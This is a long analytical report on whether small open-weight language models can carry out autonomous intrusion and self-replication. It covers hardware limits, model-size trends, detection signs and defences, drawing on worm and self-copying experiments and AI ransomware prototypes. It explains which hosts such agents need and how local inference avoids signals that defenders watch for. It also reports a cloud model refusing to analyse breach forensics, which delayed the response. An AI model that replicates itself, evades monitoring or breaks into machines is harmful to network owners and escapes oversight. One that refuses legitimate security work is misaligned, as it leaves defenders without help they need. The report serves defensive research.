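| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |

The model size needed to score about 61% on the science exam fell to one-eighth in less than seven months. But the smallest model did far worse than the larger ones on the broader exam, so it hadn't matched them overall.

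Open models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI put the general gap at four months in May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity, using the open model GLM-5.3. Both figures are for the best open models of any size, not just those that fit on a gaming card.

Palisade's experiment allows a rough estimate of the lag for one of those smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter model it tested, released no later than May 2026, sometimes copied itself, while GPT-5, from August 2025, never did. The smaller model therefore did better on that task than OpenAI's best model from at most nine months earlier. But this isn't a reliable measure of the lag on consumer hardware, because GPT-5 had to install a much larger model and the smaller model ran on a data-centre GPU.

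### How fast the size needed for a fixed score falls

Researchers at Tsinghua University have estimated this rate for general benchmarks. They measure a model's capability density, which is roughly the number of parameters its performance should require divided by the number it has. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that they fitted the trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for reasoning tests.

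If the slower rate also applied to intrusion, the size needed after *t* months would be

size now ÷ 2^(*t* ÷ 3.5).

There are good reasons to doubt that an intrusion task that needs 27 billion parameters today would need about 2.5 billion a year from now, and no experiment supports that forecast.

Factual knowledge at a given model size hasn't improved the way reasoning has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. If knowledge had followed the same trend as reasoning, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but they didn't rise at all. The study attributes the progress on reasoning tests to more efficient use of the parameters that handle language and procedures.

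To carry out an intrusion, an agent has to know about particular programs and flaws and work out what to do with that knowledge. A harness can supply some of the facts the model lacks, as the Toronto team's did, but the parameter count is then an even less complete measure of the whole system.

Progress also varies by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of training computation. Estimates from earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the best attainable score in mathematics kept rising.

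This is consistent with the finding that models need fewer parameters for the same score. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can halve a model's size and train it on twice as much text for about the same computation. Epoch AI reports that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Some of the progress in small models therefore comes from longer training, and nobody knows whether that helps with intrusion as much as with exams.

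### Why intrusion may follow a different trend

Exam scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles a long attack, so scores and attack ability could improve at different rates. Developers also have a commercial reason to raise exam scores, while some try to limit their models' hacking skills, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But models could improve at intrusion faster than the general trend. Developers are working hard to make models better at programming and using tools, and those skills carry over to attacks even when nobody intends it. A small gain in reliability could also take a model from never finishing an attack to sometimes finishing one.

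Measuring how quickly the minimum size for intrusion is falling would require testing models of several sizes and release years on the same targets with the same harness. The closest published comparison, the rise from 0% to 13% between Palisade's two 35-billion-parameter models, covers only one size and two releases.

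## Which machines could run such a model

A model's size limits which computers can run it. Researchers have demonstrated self-replication with models of at least 27 billion parameters, simple exploits with 14 billion, and two very easy break-ins with 8 billion. The table shows which broad classes of machine can run models of these sizes at 4 bits per parameter, although many of the experiments used higher precision.

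| Machine | Typical memory | Tested sizes that would fit | Attack results on such a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU server | 80 GB or more per GPU | up to 122 billion | worm, self-replication |
| Workstation with a professional card | up to 96 GB | up to 122 billion | worm (some of the Toronto GPUs) |
| Gaming PC with a large card | 24–32 GB | 27 and 35 billion | beginner puzzles only, with smaller models |
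| Ordinary laptop | 8–16 GB, shared | 8 billion, sometimes 14 billion | two very easy break-ins, on "ordinary hardware" |
| Phone | 4–12 GB, shared | 1.5 billion, sometimes 8 billion | none |
| Small connected device | 4 GB or much less | up to 1.5 billion, often none | none that included a break-in |

### What each class could hold

The evidence is strongest for GPU servers. Palisade's 27- and 35-billion-parameter models each ran on one 80 GB card, and Air and colleagues used two such cards for the 122-billion-parameter model. Guan and colleagues list more memory for newer Nvidia cards, with 141 GB on the H200 and at least 192 GB on Blackwell data-centre GPUs.

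The Toronto worm used both data-centre hardware and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which the paper describes as workstation cards and which have 96 GB of memory. A powerful desktop computer in an engineering office or film studio could therefore hold the worm's model.

The gap between the models a machine can hold and the attacks demonstrated on it is widest for gaming cards. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B that Willison tried takes up 16.8 GB, so a 24 GB card could hold it with about 7 GB to spare. But nobody appears to have published an intrusion by that model on a gaming card. The attack tests that used gaming cards were Nordio and Lotto's, in which two much smaller models solved puzzles written for high-school students.

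Most laptops have little or no separate graphics memory, so the model has to share the main memory with everything else. Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage* reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that entry-level laptops will stay at 8 GB and high-end ones will mostly have 16 GB. Windows 11 alone needs at least 4 GB. On an 8 GB laptop, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would fill the other 4 GB, leaving no room for the context. A 16 GB laptop could hold that model with a long context, or a 14-billion-parameter model, which takes 7 GB, with a shorter one.

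The University of Virginia team used ordinary hardware to run the 8-billion-parameter model that carried out the two break-ins in the table. Dreadnode's smaller model ran on the Windows PC it was attacking, but it didn't have to break in.

Phones have about as much memory as cheap laptops. The average was 8.4 GB in December 2025, and about 11 GB for phones costing $600 or more, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2025). Counterpoint Research considers 12 GB enough to run a language model on the phone. A 12 GB phone might hold an 8-billion-parameter model, but there seem to be no published attack results from a model running on a phone. The tests of models small enough for a cheaper phone covered simple scripts and ran on a data-centre GPU.

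Small connected devices vary the most in memory. The Android TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment had 4 GB each, while many cameras and sensors have well under 1 GB. A 360-million-parameter model at 4 bits needs 0.18 GB, so a model of that size would fit on many of these devices. However, the models of that size that Hortea and colleagues tested could at best write a short program some of the time. Anthropic's tests on TV boxes and simulated Android devices did not include a break-in.

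### Why fitting in memory is not enough

A model that fits may still be too slow to be of much use. To write one token, a dense model has to read all its parameters from memory. When it handles a single request at a time, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed of the memory sets a ceiling:

most tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token.

A dense 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter reads 13.5 GB from memory for every token. Nvidia rates the memory of an 80 GB A100 at about 2,000 GB a second. A PC that runs the model on its CPU, with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory, can read at most 89.6 GB a second.

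| | A100 GPU | PC with an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 2,000 GB/s | 89.6 GB/s |
| Most tokens per second | 148 | 6.6 |
| Least time to write 100,000 tokens | 11 minutes | 4 hours 11 minutes |

These figures are calculated from rated memory speeds, and real systems are slower. Measurements show the same pattern. In the software-crash experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, halving the memory used by a model's parameters made it generate text 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, which shared one model, generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

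The 22-fold gap in the table probably understates the difference over a whole attack. An agent spends much of its time reading tool output, and its reading speed depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. GPUs usually have an even bigger lead in arithmetic.

Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap because the processor reads only their active parameters for each token. For a 35B-A3B model at 4 bits, that is about 1.5 GB, which would raise the PC's maximum speed to about 60 tokens a second. An ordinary processor is therefore not always too slow. But the whole model still has to fit in memory, and at 17.5 GB it is too large for a 16 GB laptop.

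How much a slow model matters depends on the attack. Even on GPUs, the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. If inference took up all of that time, a worm running 22 times slower would need more than three months. A slow agent could still complete a short attack on an unmonitored machine, though a login might expire or a connection might close while it was generating its next command.

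Context takes up memory and also reduces speed. Qwen3 8B at 4 bits has to read 4 GB of parameters for each token, and with 32,768 tokens of context it also has to read 4.8 GB of stored values. On the same PC, the extra reading would lower its maximum speed from about 22 tokens a second to 10. The model would be slowest late in an intrusion, when its context was longest.

A machine that hosts its own copy also needs storage for the model's files. A 4-bit version of Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model takes up 17 GB. Most PCs have room for that, but many connected devices have less than 17 GB of storage in total.

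A model would also have to share memory with whatever the machine is already running. Memory statistics count a device's total memory, including the part in use. A laptop with a browser and a video call open may have little of its 16 GB left, and loading a model anyway would slow everything else down. GPU servers have the same problem on a larger scale, because their owners buy them to keep them busy. The software that serves language models often reserves most of a GPU's memory as soon as it starts, so an 80 GB card may have only a few gigabytes left for anything else. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem by running the models on GPUs that had no other work.

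### How common capable machines are

Nvidia doesn't publish how many data-centre GPUs it ships, so Guan's Toronto team estimated the number from its revenue. They put the data-centre division's revenue at about $472 billion over four financial years and cited prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. They inferred that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million GPUs, most with at least 80 GB of memory.

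That estimate is probably too high. Nvidia's annual results for those years add up to about $371 billion, not $472 billion, and dividing that by the two prices gives 9 to 15 million GPUs. Excluding revenue from networking equipment would lower the count further, while accounting for older, cheaper GPUs would raise it. The order of magnitude still seems right, and it is consistent with an outside analyst's estimate of 3.76 million for 2023 alone.

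Air and colleagues nevertheless judge that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They give no figure, but the two assessments are compatible. Data-centre servers often contain eight GPUs, so even 16 million GPUs might mean only 2 million machines, and many of those are on private networks. A count of GPUs shipped also does not show how many are well protected. Palisade expects the fraction to grow as companies install more GPUs and capable models shrink.

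Steam, the PC games store, surveys its users' hardware every month and is the best-known source of statistics on consumer graphics cards. In July 2026, 16 GB became the most common amount of graphics memory for the first time, at 25.90% of surveyed systems, compared with 25.32% for 8 GB. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* reports that 12.88% had 12 GB and 5.43% had 24 GB, while TechRadar puts the share with 16 GB or more at 36%.

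Subtracting the systems with exactly 16 GB leaves about 10% with more. By this measure, roughly one gaming PC in ten could hold the 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B entirely in graphics memory. Heavier quantization would raise that share. Kim's 2.5-bit version of a later 27-billion-parameter model takes up 8.4 GB and would fit on a 12 GB card, but nobody appears to have published an intrusion test of it.

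Even one in ten may be too high. HotHardware points out that the most popular cards on Steam are cheaper models with 8 or 12 GB. The most common card available with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, is in 2.4% of systems, and some of those have the 8 GB version. HotHardware suspects that the survey counts ordinary memory that some computers share with a built-in graphics chip, or misreads main memory as graphics memory.

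The trend supports that suspicion. TechRadar notes that the 16 GB share was only 6.8% in August 2025, and it seems unlikely that nearly one gamer in five bought a 16 GB card in eleven months while prices were rising. Shared memory can hold a model, but it is usually much slower than a separate card's memory. The survey also covers gamers' PCs, which tend to have better graphics hardware than office PCs.

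### The memory shortage of 2026

Data centres are competing with consumer devices for memory. The market research company IDC (2025) explains that manufacturers have moved production from the memory used in phones and PCs to the more profitable kinds used in AI data centres. This has raised prices and led device makers to economise.

In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) predicted that the cheapest phones would go back to 4 GB of RAM. I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* reports that this was happening by the second quarter of 2026, and that mid-range phones were returning to 8 GB and high-end phones were settling on 12 GB instead of 16.

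Average phone memory is still rising, to a projected 8.5 GB for 2026, but makers are dropping their cheapest models, which have the least memory, and this raises the average even if the remaining models gain none. IDC (2026) found that Android makers' low-end sales fell by almost 60% in the second quarter from a year earlier. People who would have bought those phones may keep their old ones.

The same shortage may also be affecting PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* reports that the share of gaming PCs with 32 GB of main memory fell by more than 5% in the October 2026 survey, while 8 GB and 16 GB machines became more common. Such a sudden fall probably has more to do with which users Steam happened to survey, since millions of people don't remove memory from their computers in a month. The shortage, which the article raises as a possible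 cause, may still have contributed.

Forecasters expect the shortage to last. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reports projections that memory prices will keep climbing through 2027. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports a later, slightly more optimistic outlook from TrendForce, which lowered its forecast for 2027 in late November and expects contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028.

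The memory shortage slows the spread of laptops and phones that could hold a larger model, but it doesn't affect the ones people already own. It speeds the spread of data-centre machines that can run much bigger models, because the memory that consumers aren't getting goes into them. Models can also still improve at a given size. If an 8-billion-parameter model could do what now takes 27 billion parameters, existing 16 GB laptops could run it.

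### Hosting a model and being attacked by one

A machine can host a model if it has enough free memory and speed. It is open to attack if an intruder can reach it and it has a weakness that the model can exploit. A machine can meet either condition without meeting the other. A cheap camera with a default password is easy to take over but can't run a useful model. A well-maintained GPU server might resist every attempt to break in, even though it could easily run one.

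In the Toronto experiment, the worm could infect a machine that didn't run the model. On the imaginary company network, 28 of the 33 machines were not GPU hosts, so copies of the worm there had to use a model running elsewhere. The machine where each outbreak started didn't need a GPU either, because the scenario assumed that the worm had already captured suitable hosts outside the company, and these ran the model at first.

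A worm that copies its own model to each machine it captures has far fewer possible targets, because every machine must be both vulnerable and able to run the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one machine in 20 is vulnerable and one in 100 can run the model, and that these properties are independent. A worm whose model runs elsewhere could take over one machine in 20, but a worm that must install its model each time could use only one in 2,000. This difference illustrates why Palisade considers finding suitable GPU servers the likely bottleneck for its kind of attack, while the Toronto worm could spread to almost any machine.

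If the model runs on a separate host, the captured machines need a working connection to it, and having too few hosts can create a bottleneck. In the Toronto design, requests moved to another GPU host if one became overloaded or unavailable, which requires more than one such host.

An attacker can also rent a machine to run the model instead of capturing one. Air and colleagues put the price of renting one A100 at $1–2 an hour, so the scarcity of GPUs among potential victims doesn't stop an attacker who can pay. But renting brings back one of the controls that open-weight models otherwise escape, because a cloud company can ask who its customers are and close an account.

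## What defenders could detect

Nobody appears to have reported malware that carried its own language model onto a real victim's computer. In the known attacks that used AI, the model ran on another machine, usually one belonging to a commercial service. Most of the evidence about what defenders would see if an attacker used a small local model therefore comes from the same laboratory experiments that measured what such models can do.

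### Cases found so far

PromptLock looked at first like an exception, but it was an academic prototype. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of program that extorts victims by encrypting or stealing their files. ESET said PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b "locally" to write its scripts, according to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*. ESET already suspected that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, according to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* confirms that it came from an academic study. The study was Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), *Ransomware 3.0*, from New York University. Its prototype matches ESET's description, including the programming languages.

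The infected machine in the New York experiment held only a small program, which sent requests over the network to a server running the model, so the word "locally" is misleading. The experiment began after the break-in, and the prototype did not raise its privileges or spread. The experiment shows that a 20-billion-parameter model can direct an attack on a machine that someone has already infected, but not that it can carry out an autonomous intrusion.

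Real attackers have used remote models too. You et al. cite a Google report on malware that queries a language model while it runs. One example is PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug (The Hacker News, 2025), which a state-sponsored group used in active operations. Ukraine's computer emergency team noticed LameHug in phishing emails in July 2025. CPO Magazine reports that it used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models on its servers. The agent in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed did far more of the work than LameHug's model, and it ran on Anthropic's own service.

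*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks up to four commercial models what to do next and takes the action with the most votes. No person has to send it commands. Cisco Talos, the security team that found it, linked its developer to forums about payment-card fraud but could not confirm that anyone had deployed it. The public version contained placeholder account keys, so Talos never saw the whole system work.

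| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock (2025) | gpt-oss-20b | separate server | research prototype |
| LameHug, or PROMPTSTEAL (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Hugging Face | real attacks |
| MalTerminal (2025) | GPT-4 | OpenAI | no evidence of any |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | Claude | Anthropic | real attacks |
| CLOSEDQUORUM (2026) | up to four commercial models | their providers | none confirmed |

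The closest thing to malware with its own model is still the prototype Clark described, which was also a research project and used a model on the Windows PC it was attacking.

AI malware of any kind seems to be rare outside laboratories. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on customers' machines. The other 97% or so existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. The count can't include anything those products missed, so it is better evidence that such malware is rare than that defenders catch all of it.

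The lack of reported cases is also fairly weak evidence, because security companies have only recently begun to look for malware that runs a model on the victim's machine. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Talos toolkit that sorts descriptions of suspicious files. One of its filters picks out files that mention local inference software, but a match is only a reason to examine a file, since many legitimate programs mention the same software.

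Criminals have already hidden malware inside model files. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts every download as a victim, but the malware in a downloaded file may never have run.

### What a local model leaves behind

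Air and colleagues list the signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new processes running inference software, and network scanning. All except the scanning come from the model itself, so they appear only on machines that receive or run it. If attackers keep the model on their own hardware, the victim sees only signs of the attack, such as scanning. PolySwarm's *UAT-10147 uses AI-assisted workflows to deploy Spectre backdoor* reports such a case, in which Talos found AI attack tools on servers that a criminal group controlled.

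File size is probably the most distinctive sign. CLOSEDQUORUM, which relies on remote models, is a 16.4 MB program, while a 4-bit copy of Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model is about a thousand times larger. At full precision, that model takes up 55.6 GB and would take at least seven minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second network. The 119 GB of files for the 122-billion-parameter model would take about 16 minutes. An office PC rarely receives that much data at once from another machine in the building.

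Once the model is running, its parameters stay in memory, and the processor or GPU is under heavy load whenever it generates text. On an ordinary PC, a 27-billion-parameter model could keep memory in heavy use for hours. A new inference process is an even clearer sign, and on a web server that has never run a language model, defenders would have reason to investigate it regardless of what it is doing.

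In the University of Virginia experiment, the container that held the controller used at most 0.31% of the processor and 47 MB of memory. The researchers (You and colleagues) warn against reading these low figures as evidence of stealth, because they exclude the model, which ran outside the container. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB even at 4 bits each, roughly 100 times as much memory, and the researchers expect inference to be far more conspicuous than the controller.

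The attack itself leaves signs too. Guan and colleagues found that copies of the Toronto worm regularly contacted other machines on unusual ports, added their own login keys to the computers they captured, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. The researchers note that these behaviors are specific to their prototype, so another worm might not show them.

Failed attempts are likely to be a more general sign, because every small model tested so far has made many of them. The Toronto worm failed in about 660 takeover attempts over 15 runs. That is 44 per run, or about six a day on a network of 33 machines, and each attempt could involve many commands. The Virginia agent failed at 49 tasks in about 12.5 minutes in total, or one every 15 seconds.

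You et al. report that their controller detected these failures with little overhead, flagging when the model repeated the same kind of command, reached a dead end or used a tool that didn't suit the service. But the controller had access to every command the model proposed, and a real defender would see only what reached a monitored machine. The researchers plan to test whether their records are enough to identify an agent from its behaviour alone.

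### How much time defenders would have

The Toronto worm took five days to reach half of its network, or roughly seven hours per machine, even though many copies were working at once. WannaCry, by comparison, infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Guan and colleagues expect the pace to increase as hardware and models improve.

Palisade's agents were much faster, taking 30 to 60 minutes to make each new copy. This gap is weak evidence of which model was quicker, because the Toronto figure includes time spent finding machines and on failed attacks, while the Palisade figure covers only successful copies onto a target named in the instructions. A real outbreak would include the searching and the failures, so its pace would probably be closer to Toronto's, at least with models like these.

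Air and colleagues compare their figure with the 10 days that a typical company takes to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. Ten days would be long enough for a chain of 240 to 480 copies if every attempt succeeded and another suitable machine were always within reach, but neither condition is realistic. The comparison is more worrying for the Toronto worm, which took over 70% of its network in seven days.

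The 10-day figure may not apply to agents like these, because it is a median for all kinds of intrusion, including careful ones by skilled people. An agent that fails several times a day might be noticed sooner if someone is watching for failures.

### Whether a smaller model is easier to notice

A smaller model is harder to notice on a machine because there is less to transfer, store and keep in memory. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model would slow down a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and the laptop's user would probably notice. The attack itself is probably easier to detect when the model is smaller, because smaller models tend to make more mistakes.

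*Ransomware 3.0* comes closest to measuring how a model's size affects what defenders could detect. Raz and colleagues ran the same prototype with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model used more tokens on most tasks and often had to correct faulty scripts. The larger one also needed retries, but mainly because it had refused a request. Monitoring software can record a faulty script because it has already run on the victim's machine, whereas a refusal produces only another exchange with the model.

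Some mistakes set off no alarm. In eight cases, gpt-oss-20b wrote an encryption script that ran, but only one implemented the cipher correctly. The larger model implemented it correctly every time. In rare cases, a cipher error could leave the victim's files unrecoverable.

A simple calculation shows why failures matter so much. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that each failure alerts someone with probability *d*, and that the agent keeps trying. The chance that it succeeds before anyone is alerted is

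*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

The table applies this to the success rates of the Virginia agent (11%) and the Toronto worm (34%).

| Chance that a failure alerts someone | Agent that succeeds 11% of the time | Agent that succeeds 34% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 55% | 84% |
| 50% | 20% | 51% |

The less reliable agent does nearly as well as the other on a network where defenders rarely notice failures, but much worse where they watch closely. The figures are only an illustration, because the two experiments had different targets and real agents often repeat the same failure instead of making independent attempts. If quantization adds errors, it could bring a model's results closer to those of the less reliable agent.

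The NetSecGame simulation, the only one to have tested models of different sizes against a defender, gives mixed support for the trade-off. On the simplest layout, the 7-billion-parameter Hackphyr kept 64% of its wins when the defender was present, while GPT-4, a much larger model, kept 83%. On the two harder layouts, the models lost similar shares of their wins. Hackphyr was trained for the game and GPT-4 was not, which may have hidden a difference due to size.

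### Why the signs may be ambiguous

Owners of machines with powerful GPUs often use them to run AI, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that large model transfers and inference servers are routine on such machines. The most distinctive traces of a local model are therefore least useful to defenders on the machines best able to run one. The copies in the experiment also differed in how they moved the files and set up the software, so a detection rule that matched one exact configuration would have missed many of them.

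Local inference also removes a connection that defenders could look for. LameHug had to contact Hugging Face and CLOSEDQUORUM has to contact commercial providers, but a model on the captured machine needs no outside service. You et al. stress that they inferred this from the design and did not measure any ability to escape detection. Some traffic remains, because the model's files still have to reach the machine and, in the Toronto design, every captured machine without its own model sent requests to a machine that had one.

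Raz and colleagues argue that malware which writes new code on every run defeats traditional defences, because no two copies look alike. McBroom argues that AI changes how malicious code is written but not how it behaves, so existing products that monitor behaviour catch it as usual. Both can be right, since Raz and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to software that recognises known files. However, McBroom's employer sells behaviour-monitoring products, and few of the malware samples had ever reached a real machine.

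None of the experiments with small models settles what defenders could detect, because none included a working defence. The Toronto and Palisade targets were undefended, You and colleagues tested no defensive product, and Raz and colleagues recorded what their prototype did without trying to stop it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model rather than a small one, sometimes succeeded against machines with antivirus software.

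### What the evidence suggests defenders do

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into segments and checking every request for access, including those from inside the network. Against a worm like the Toronto one, segmentation should help by limiting which machines a copy can attack, and it can cut off a copy on a camera or printer from the GPU host it depends on. Against a worm that installs a model on every machine, segmentation would only limit the targets.

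They also recommend fast patching, with automated checks that each patch works, because their worm could use information about a new flaw soon after it was published. An organisation can use AI tools to search its own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does, but this helps only if someone fixes them. A fully patched network could still contain many general mistakes, such as default passwords and exposed services. Averaged across machines, the worm's success rate was 55% against these mistakes and 52% against published flaws. Removing software that a machine doesn't need reduces both kinds of weakness.

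The Toronto worm spread much faster once it had a file of administrator passwords, and Palisade's agents found login details inside the web applications they attacked. Giving each machine its own administrator password and keeping those passwords out of applications would have removed the easiest route in both experiments.

A list of approved machines and models would help a company distinguish some unauthorized inference processes on its GPU servers from legitimate ones. The company could investigate anything not on the list, including a familiar program that has started serving an unfamiliar model. The list would also help it check whether anyone had downloaded one of the malicious files that Düzgün found.

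For malware that relies on a remote model, Raz and colleagues suggest restricting which AI services a network's machines can contact. That would not stop malware that runs a local model, but two of their other suggestions apply wherever the model runs. Defenders can monitor access to sensitive files and plant decoy files that legitimate users have no reason to open. An agent that searches a computer for valuable data may open a decoy before it has done much damage.

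You et al. put the most emphasis on monitoring sequences of commands. Any one command from an agent may look like ordinary administration, and the next run may use different commands. A long series of failed commands, each slightly different from the last and aimed at one service after another, is harder to mistake for normal work. This monitoring relies on the main weakness of today's small models, which is their difficulty recovering from errors, so it should become less effective as they improve.

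Defenders also have to respond quickly. Air et al. think copies arriving every 30 to 60 minutes would outpace people who isolate machines by hand, which is an argument for letting software disconnect a suspicious machine first and having a person review it afterwards. A captured machine can provide unusually good evidence, because the agent's instructions, outputs and tool calls may still be on it. You et al. expect investigators to need these to work out why an agent did what it did. Investigators may also need their own AI model that will read this material. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.
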